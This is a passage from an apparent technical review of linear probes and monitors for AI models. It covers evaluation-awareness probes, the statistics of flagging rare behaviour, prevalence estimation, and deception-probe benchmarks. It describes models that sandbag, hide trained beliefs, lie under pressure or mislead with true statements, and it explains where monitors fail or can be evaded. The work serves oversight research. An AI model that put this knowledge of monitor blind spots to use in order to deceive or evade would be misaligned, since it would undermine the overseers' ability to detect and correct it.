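A claim that a probe detects hidden knowledge of mistakes needs the controls, but they could remove too much. If the same internal uncertainty affects both the probe score and the model's confidence, controlling for confidence removes part of what the probe is meant to measure. So 57.7% is not an estimate of how much of the signal is spurious. The remaining signal does seem useful. When Carmichael flagged the 20% of outputs with the highest scores, the probes caught errors that confidence missed, and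 these made up 10.9–13.4% of all errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task.

### Does the direction belong to the concept or to the prompt?

Probes for evaluation awareness are a difficult case because the prompt that announces a test also defines the concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tested six ways of announcing an evaluation against six ways of describing ordinary use, such as a private chat or a half-finished job for a user. This gave 36 contrasts, each with identical task text on both sides. Two directions from the same contrast, built with separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while the cosine between directions from different contrasts averaged 0.37.

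Adding tasks doesn't help, because the task text largely cancels when one side is subtracted from the other. The direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. The near-perfect agreement between halves therefore shows only that the same two framings give the same direction.

About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all contrasts, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary framing. Two directions with neither framing in common should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. The reported average is higher because some pairs share one framing. If we treat the framings as random draws, averaging over six evaluation framings and six ordinary ones would raise the cosine between directions from two independently written sets to about 0.70.

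When the study kept the evaluation framing the same but used three descriptions of ordinary use, the correlation between evaluation-awareness score and model size across four Qwen models was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on the description. Four models are very few, but the variation wasn't just noise from the test items, since the study's 36 slopes were similar when estimated on separate halves of the items.

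Scherbakov and colleagues got similar directions from five prompt formats. Both sides of each contrast in their study had the same format, so most of its effect cancelled. In the evaluation study, the two sides differed only in framing. The two findings seem opposed, but they are compatible if a direction depends heavily on the text that differs between positive and negative examples, and much less on the text they share.

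Two other details of the story experiment fit this explanation. Scherbakov and colleagues note that contrasting a concept with a different opposite can give a different direction. Changing the model that wrote the stories, which does change the contrasting text, lowered the cosine to about 0.87. That is still far above 0.37, probably because each of their directions averages over hundreds of stories, while each framing in the evaluation study is a single fixed passage.

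The format effects that didn't cancel were largely shared across concepts. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the total change between formats. Scherbakov and colleagues attribute this to register, the style of language that suits a situation. Register would explain why concepts such as verbosity were the most sensitive to format, while the direction for comforting versus tormenting barely changed.

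Matching the examples more closely solves only part of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching does protect against those differences, but if the evaluation prompts all mention a test or benchmark, the probe may detect the mention and not whether the model represents the prompt as a test.

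Test sets can have the same flaw. A widely used one for evaluation awareness contrasts multiple-choice questions with real user requests. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. The study also built directions after randomly swapping the labels within training pairs, so the labels carried no consistent information about evaluation. It scored directions by how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. For four models with published scores, the directions built from swapped labels reached 70–116% of the published value. A high score on this test set is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

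*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses a better design that varies context and format separately. It includes evaluations that look like casual conversation, and real user requests that a language model has rewritten as benchmark questions. A probe that responds only to format would misclassify both. But the rewriting could introduce its own nuisance attribute if the language model's style differs from that of real benchmarks.

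## What do a probe's flags tell us when the behaviour is rare?

When a behaviour is rare, most of a probe's flags can be false alarms even if the probe is very accurate. The flags are still useful for choosing which inputs to check more carefully. With some trusted labels, they can also help estimate how common the behaviour is. Both uses depend heavily on the false positive rate. Numbers below that aren't attributed to a study are calculated.

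### Precision depends on prevalence

Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate and π the prevalence. The flagged positives make up a share rπ of all inputs, and the flagged negatives make up f(1 − π). The share of flags that are true is therefore

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million conversations, the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 0.94% of the flagged conversations are deceptive. That is 94 times the rate among all conversations, but it is still low because only 0.01% of all conversations are deceptive.

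Perfect recall, meaning that the probe catches all 100 deceptive conversations, would raise precision to only 0.99%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half of its flags to be correct, the probe could flag only about one in every 10,500 honest conversations.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are, though its AUROC is the same. Since people rarely know the true prevalence, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks may be more common.

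### AUROC says little about low false positive rates

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. False positive rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe could therefore catch nothing at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99. A probe that catches 90% of positives with no false alarms and ranks the remaining positives at random would be far better for a rare behaviour, but its AUROC would be only 0.95.

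If the noise is normally distributed, the simple model from the first section lets us calculate recall from AUROC. The model's separation is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, so recall is Φ(d − 2.33).

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 27% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
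| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Real probes follow this table only loosely. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that detected high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.945. At a threshold that produced 1.0% false positives on the test set, it caught 50% of positives, close to the 47% that the table's model predicts. A probe that predicted whether a language model would refuse a request had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.934, but caught 72% of positives at 1.8% false positives, where the table's model predicts 52%.

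In a third test, Gao used a probe to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the stricter of two thresholds. The two figures measure different things, because the AUROC is for single attempts, while the threshold applied to the highest score over up to ten attempts at the same task. Still, a developer who looked only at the AUROC would not have known that the probe missed every positive case at that threshold.

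### How much data does a threshold need?

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m honest conversations. The true false positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores fall below the level that a share α of honest conversations exceed, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To bring that probability down to 5%, the developer needs 59 honest conversations when α is 5%, 299 when α is 1%, and about 30,000 when α is 0.01%.

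Gao applied a rule of this kind. One setting had only 23 independent negatives, too few to set a threshold even for a limit of 10%. Small samples also make the threshold stricter than it needs to be. The high-stakes probe's limit was 5%, but with 69 negatives the rule produced a threshold that gave 1.0%. Under the simple model, the probe's recall would be 73% at 5%, instead of 47%.

The guarantee holds only if later inputs resemble the calibration inputs. In the test with malicious instructions, Gao's thresholds were set for a limit of 10% but gave 19–20% on the test set. *CURA* (2026) reports that the false alarm rate of a monitor for computer-use agents tripled when the agents used a stronger planning model, although the scores were still somewhat informative. When nearly all flags are false, tripling the false alarm rate cuts precision to about a third.

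Recall is harder to measure because positives are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with only one to ten positives, training with many extra negatives usually works better than training on equal numbers of each. But measuring recall requires more positives that the probe hasn't seen. If a probe catches ten out of ten of these, its recall could still plausibly be as low as 74%.

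### False alarms over many tokens or turns

A monitor that checks every token or turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n checks has a false positive rate of p and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a rate of 5% per check, this is 40% over ten checks. With only 0.1% per token, it is 63% over 1,000 tokens.

Checks within a conversation aren't independent, because the tokens share a topic and style and each activation depends on the tokens before it. If the probe responds to role-play, a long story may raise every score. Gao notes that without the independence assumption, if each of n checks has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation can be anywhere from p to np. It is p when the same conversations trigger every check, and np when no conversation has more than one false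 alarm. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. If the scores are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 25%.

The developer can avoid the problem by measuring false alarms per conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe conversation as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold. If k of n safe calibration conversations do so, their simpler rule accepts the threshold only if

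(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, however strongly the steps depend on each other, as long as future conversations resemble the calibration ones. In their tests, which used scores from separate verifier models, this single threshold was competitive with more complicated sequential tests and usually raised correct alarms earlier. Converting each score to a calibrated probability does not give the same guarantee, because even perfect calibration at every step does not directly determine the false alarm rate over a whole sequence (*E-valuator*, 2025).

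In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models checked reasoning one step at a time, and a single flagged step was enough to reject the whole argument. The monitors' specificity ranged from 17.8% to 96.7%. Longer arguments gave each monitor more chances to make a mistake. For the same reason, a threshold set on ten-turn conversations will probably produce too many false alarms on hundred-turn ones.

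The timing of a probe's flags can matter as well. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to warn that a language model was about to fall into a repetition loop. They allowed at most 5% of healthy responses to ever raise an alarm. In one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96 for whole responses, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst. The AUROC didn't reflect this difference because it was calculated from only the highest score in each response, which usually came from deep inside the loop.

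### The arithmetic of a second check

A developer can send flagged conversations to a slower and more accurate check, such as a stronger language model. Suppose this second check catches 90% of the deceptive conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. For the million conversations above, the numbers are:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
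| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Flagged by both | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The average compute per conversation is c₁ + qc₂, where c₁ is the compute used by the probe, c₂ is the compute used by the second check and q is the share of conversations the probe flags. Here q is about 1%, so if the second check uses as much compute as generating the reply, running it only on flagged conversations adds about 1% to the total compute.

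The second check can't recover positives the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be fairly loose. In the simple model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56% of positives at a 1% false positive rate and 80% at 5%. The looser threshold therefore raises the most that the two stages can catch together, but requires about five times as many second checks.

The second check's error rates have to be measured on conversations that the probe flagged, because these are unusual. If role-play causes errors in both stages, the second check might wrongly flag 10% of the honest conversations it receives instead of 1%. Both stages would then wrongly flag about 1,000 honest conversations, and precision would fall from 46% to 8%.

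### Estimating prevalence from flags

Flags can also help to estimate how common a behaviour is, even when nobody knows which flags are true. The share of flagged inputs is the denominator of the precision formula:

a = rπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the estimate that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

π = (a − f) / (r − f).

In the table of counts from the first section, the probe flagged 16.6% of conversations, with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 10%. The formula gives 0.066/0.66, or 10%, which is the correct share of conversations with the behaviour.

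When a behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate f can make the prevalence estimate badly wrong. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 95% and the actual false positive rate is 1.1%. The probe then flags 1.194% of inputs. If the analyst assumes a false positive rate of 1.0%, the estimated prevalence is 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the actual false positive rate were 0.9%, the same assumption would give an estimate slightly below zero.

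An error in recall biases the estimate much less than an error in the false positive rate. For small errors of equal size, the bias from a wrong false positive rate is (1 − π)/π times the bias from a wrong recall, or 999 times at a prevalence (π) of 0.1%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derived this ratio for a related estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, and it also holds here.

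Measuring the false positive rate f accurately enough can take more work than measuring prevalence directly. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, an analyst could ignore the probe and carefully label about 100,000 random inputs. If f is 1%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would need about 1.1 million trusted negatives for the same accuracy. Using that estimate makes sense only if negatives are very easy to obtain, for example from a source known to be harmless, and the probe has the same false positive rate on them as on the negatives in the monitored data.

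### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total without estimating recall or the false positive rate. The analyst labels a random calibration sample, measures how far the flag share there differs from the true share, and subtracts this difference:

π = flag share in all inputs − (flag share − true share in the calibration sample).

In the table of counts, the probe has 90 false positives and 24 false negatives per 1,000 conversations, so it overcounts by 66 per 1,000, or 6.6 percentage points. Subtracting that from the flagged rate of 16.6% again gives the true rate of 10%.

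A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the probe:

π = true share in the calibration sample + λ × (flag share in all inputs − flag share in the calibration sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the probe. When unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, the best λ is precision plus negative predictive value minus 1. This is the same factor that shrinks differences between flagged and unflagged inputs.

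Rogan–Gladen works when prevalence changes, as long as the probe's recall and false positive rate are the same in the calibration data and the new data. Basic prediction-powered inference needs the probe's average error to stay the same, and that error depends on prevalence. Suppose deception rises from 10% to 20% of conversations after the analyst has collected the calibration sample, and the probe now flags 23.2%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 20%, while prediction-powered inference subtracts the old average error of 6.6 points and gives 16.6%. If the probe's recall or false positive rate changes, both methods fail, and the analyst needs a new random sample.

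The next table shows standard errors for a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 95%, a random calibration sample of 10,000 inputs and an unlimited number of unlabelled inputs. It uses the large-sample variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The figures are rough because the calibration sample contains only about ten positives.

| Method | Standard error at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
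|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0.032 points | 0.032 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.106 points | 0.013 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.100 points | 0.012 points |
| PPI++ | 0.030 points | 0.012 points |

When the false positive rate is ten times the prevalence, Rogan–Gladen and basic prediction-powered inference are about a third as accurate as the labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving the probe a weight of about 0.09, but it is only slightly more accurate than the labels alone. When the false positive rate is a tenth of the prevalence, all three methods improve accuracy about as much as collecting six or seven times as many labels would.

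### How the two methods performed in 2026

The recent evidence comes from language models that judge text or label content, not from probes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports a test in which two language models judged which of two chatbots' answers people would prefer. The researchers used human choices for a random 10% of the comparisons, or roughly 40 to 50 labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the win rate averaged 76–96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless. PPI++ intervals were 27–30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. The raw judge results were sometimes so biased that their intervals never contained the true value.

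Shen and colleagues improved on PPI++ by estimating prevalence, recall and the false positive rate together, while keeping the two error rates within ranges suggested by the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. A version that grouped inputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The ranges introduce a small bias, so they are worth using mainly when labels are scarce.

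Reusing error rates across models can give a wrong estimate whose confidence interval excludes the true value. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, using a third to mark their answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but Rogan–Gladen, with one set of error rates for both models, estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at marking the first model's answers, with a recall minus false positive rate of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the second model. Fiedler shows that the bias from such a mismatch is inversely proportional to recall minus the false positive rate. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly found that the first model was more accurate, but it estimated a lead of 15 points, and its interval also excluded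 the true value.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. A language model labels a sample of content to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break a policy. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would overstate prevalence by 90%. They normally report the uncorrected figure, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

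### A detector that raises no flags

Neither formula is informative when a detector never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automatic quality gate checked 100 conversations with an agent that took food and drink orders. It flagged none of them, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the error rates are.

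Zhang and colleagues put the gate's recall at roughly 20%, but that is the share of recurring problem types it caught, such as 2 of 9 in one batch, not the share of individual conversations. Recall for these 23 defects was probably much lower, because a gate with an independent 20% chance of catching each one would miss them all only 0.6% of the time. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the language-model judge's quality scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate again flagged none.

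If we knew that the probe's recall was 20%, we could tentatively infer from no flags in 100 conversations that prevalence was below about 15%. Without a reliable estimate of recall, we can't infer anything about prevalence from the lack of flags. PPI++ would still give a usable estimate, because with no flags it reduces to the average of the human labels.

### What carries over to probes?

The formulas apply to any yes-or-no flag, including a probe's, and reusing error rates is dangerous for probes too. The interval widths and error sizes don't carry over, because they depend on how accurate the judges were and how common the outcome was. In the chatbot comparisons, for instance, the true win rates were all close to 50%.

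A probe depends on the activations of one model, so it usually needs new error rates when the model changes, unlike a language-model judge, which can read text from any model. Changes in what users talk about can matter just as much. In the earlier example, the probe's false positive rate was 10% for ordinary conversations and 39% for role-play. If the share of role-play rises from 5% to 10% while deception stays rare, Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would raise the estimated deception rate by about 2 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference with an old calibration sample would produce a similar error.

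For deception, the trusted labels may be the weakest part of the estimate. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and careful reviewers mistakenly label one honest conversation in 1,000 as deceptive, the estimated prevalence roughly doubles, and neither method can detect the error.

A probe may be most useful for estimating how common a rare behaviour is when it is used to choose which inputs people label. Dobi and colleagues sample content with higher risk scores more often, then weight each item to cancel its higher chance of selection. In production, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In their simulations, making the risk scores less accurate widened the range of estimates by up to 63%. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the prevalence because the scores affected the choice of items but not the labels.

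The same approach could work with the probe that has 95% recall and 1% false positives. If the analyst labels 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged inputs and weights each group's rate by its share of all inputs, the standard error at a prevalence of 0.1% is about 0.011 percentage points, compared with 0.030 for PPI++ on a random sample of the same size. However, the 5,000 unflagged inputs will usually contain none of the positives that the probe missed. If the probe's recall is much lower than the analyst thinks, the analyst may have to label many more unflagged inputs to find out.

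## How reliable have probes for deception and dishonesty proved?

Probes for deception usually rank deceptive responses above honest ones very reliably when the test resembles the training data, but often fail when it doesn't. These failures often occur because the probe detects something that merely accompanied deception in training, or because responses labeled deceptive in the test may not be. Random noise explains little of the problem.

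A few rules help tell these explanations apart. Random noise can pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so an AUROC of 0.2 on a large dataset means the probe responds to something more common in the honest examples. If a new probe trained on the same dataset does well, the activations contain usable information that the old direction missed. If a probe has a high AUROC but poor accuracy, its threshold is poorly placed.

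### Apollo Research's study

Most of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set paired simple factual statements with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe learned to predict which prompt came before the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that training left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the finished statement was true. Another training set used role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

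The tests were much richer than the training data. In one, the model acts as a trading bot, trades on an inside tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising, but judged that they did not perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

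The 1% false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat, not on honest answers given under the same temptation to lie. If those honest answers scored one standard deviation higher than chat on average, the same threshold would flag about 9% of them. Under the simple model, an AUROC of 0.96 within a test corresponds to only 56% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to 73.2%. The error was only in the threshold, so it doesn't affect the probe's direction or how well the probe ranks responses.

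Thresholds caused more trouble in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive trajectories at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The simple model would predict roughly 79% and 71%, so the scores don't follow its normal distributions. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed text written by Gemini, so it detected how one model represents another's behaviour and had no access to anything Gemini computed but didn't write.

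There is also some doubt about what Apollo's tests measure. Smith and colleagues, including Chughtai, point out that the trading prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha, so the model may be deceiving its manager only as part of a story. If so, a probe that catches this deception is still useful for finding unwanted behaviour, but we don't know whether it would catch a model trying to mislead its real developers.

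### Transfer to other kinds of deception

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used Apollo's datasets to test how well probes transfer in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on the role-play responses had an AUROC of 0.874 when the trading bot confirmed its account, 0.706 on the bot's initial report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each test's own data reached 0.94–0.95 on the two trading tests and 0.87 on sandbagging.

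The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction. To find a better one, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for the components that transferred best. Probes restricted to about 8–15 of the top 100 components reached 0.929 on the trading report and 0.832 on sandbagging, with weights still fitted only to the role-play data.

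But the search used labels from the test datasets, which a developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have. When a language model instead chose components by reading examples and judging which contrasts seemed general, AUROC was 0.881 on the trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on varied styles, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. The failure therefore looks like a shift in the data that broader training can fix, at least for this family of changes. The study also tested whether the probes merely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, and removing entropy's contribution changed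 AUROC by at most 0.004.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the largest range of deception types. Their baseline, an Apollo-style probe for Gemma 2 9B, had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. Its scores ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a lie, to 0.374 on part of MASK. MASK is an honesty benchmark that records a model's answer to a neutral question, then pressures the model to contradict it. Probes trained separately on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

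They then trained probes with prompts for specific types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row is too optimistic as a forecast, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner on the same data they used to score it. The best probe on one half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice reflects real differences between probes as well as some luck. On synthetic data where they knew the type of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases.

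The largest gain was on the MASK subset, from 0.374 to 0.697. Reversing the baseline's scores would have achieved more than three quarters of that gain, reaching 0.626. The baseline seems to have responded to the wrong attribute on this subset. In one example, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the baseline flagged a truthful answer about the company's software problems. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

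Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of the statements. But each statement appears with both prompts, so the probes' direction may mainly reflect how the prompts are worded, as it did with probes for evaluation awareness.

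Successful transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly. But every lie came after the same role-play template and every honest answer came after a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned only the template. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a similar problem with sandbagging detectors that read text embeddings instead of a model's activations. The detectors had learned which model wrote the text, so recall was 89% when the test mixed responses from different models but 2% when all the responses came from the same model.

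More flexible detectors don't necessarily transfer better. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70–0.75 on other types. Detectors transferred between two tasks in which models pretended to lack an ability, but not from factual lies to role-play.

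### When breaking an instruction looks like lying

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the clearest tests for wrong attributes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them under prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The other half were correct answers to the same questions under an ordinary assistant prompt. In this design, a probe can get every example right by recognising the prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers under the persona prompt, so that only the answers differed.

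Three further tests reversed correlations that are common in training data. One made the false answer more likely than the true answer, and another gave the model a persona that privately held a false belief. The third made the correct answer break an instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

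| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat, a set of 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
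| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The labels here are debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the model is openly playing a character, such as a flat-earther. Someone who wants to detect an intention to mislead could reasonably want a probe to ignore such answers.

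That defence doesn't explain the compliance test results. Neither a misplaced bracket nor a wrong sum shows intent to deceive, so a probe for deceptive intent might have an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.170 or 0.032 means that the probe consistently gave the correct answer a higher dishonesty score than the wrong one. The probes evidently responded to whether the answer followed the instruction.

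Apollo's training data may have encouraged this. A true statement fits an instruction to be honest and conflicts with an instruction to be deceptive, so the examples labelled deceptive also seem to break their instructions. Leaving out the last five tokens should weaken this cue but may not remove it. Sensitivity to apparent instruction-breaking would also explain why Natarajan and colleagues' baseline flagged the truthful spokesperson.

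The new probe's training data included questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The correct answer to these questions breaks the instruction and is very unlikely, so the probe can't rely on compliance or likelihood. Its perfect results on the reversal tests are unsurprising because the team designed the training data to remove those correlations. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no such personas. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.900 or above in all three models.

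A probe can pass these tests and still track another wrong attribute. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three reversal tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Most of these tests use prompts that make a model lie. Cooney and colleagues also studied models trained to lie, which are closer to a model hiding its goals. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so a detector that does not flag these statements as lies may be right.

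To get better labels, researchers trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour but mention it in their written reasoning. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, and then denies having any information about her gender.

On prompted lies, the three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 in the original models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so 0.5 is chance. On the trained lies, an Apollo-style probe and a classifier that used answer probabilities fell to 0.50–0.52. The study's own probe, which reads activations after a follow-up question about lying, fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers selected models whose reasoning revealed the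 belief.

Because the beliefs were verified, unreliable labels are a much less likely explanation for these failures. Thresholds could still account for part of the drop, since balanced accuracy falls when all the scores shift, even if the probe still ranks the responses correctly.

### Misleading without saying anything false

A truth probe is meant to detect statements that the model represents as false, so it could miss a true but misleading answer. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a man who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had once had one. The reply was true but falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

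Berger first checked whether small models could do something similar. Given two examples and a choice of three answers, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth in 74 of 97 cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 67, and Mistral 7B in only 22. Berger then trained truth probes on either bare statements or answers to questions, and tested them on all three types of answer in the same format.

| Model and training format | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
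|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

A truth probe that doesn't flag a misleading truth is measuring correctly, because the statement is true. The mistake is using the probe to detect all deception. For probes that read only the statement, without the question, even the 47–57% of misleading truths that they flagged are false positives, because nothing in that text is misleading. Berger wrote these answers by hand, so the probes may have flagged them only because their wording differed from that of the training statements.

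The dialogue probes seem more promising, but they may have learned to detect answers that don't fit the question. For instance, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Testing the probes on harmless but irrelevant answers would show whether they flag those too.

Berger presents the results as evidence against Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting known falsehoods would be enough to catch strategic deception. But Smith and colleagues also suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers. If the man in court had been asked directly about a personal account, he would have had to admit having one, lie or avoid the question. Berger's objection therefore applies most strongly to a monitor that scores only the original reply.

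### Aletheia's Quest

In the summer of 2026, Cadenza Labs held *Aletheia's Quest*, a competition to build lie detectors for language models that had been induced to lie in different ways. According to the research group EleutherAI, 19 teams submitted detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some detectors could use only text, and others could also read activations. EleutherAI led for most of the month before a team called SAIN overtook it on the last day.

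The table averages AUROCs over three model families on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The baselines came from the organisers.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline language-model judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Baseline mean probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Baseline follow-up probe | 0.74 | 0.52 |
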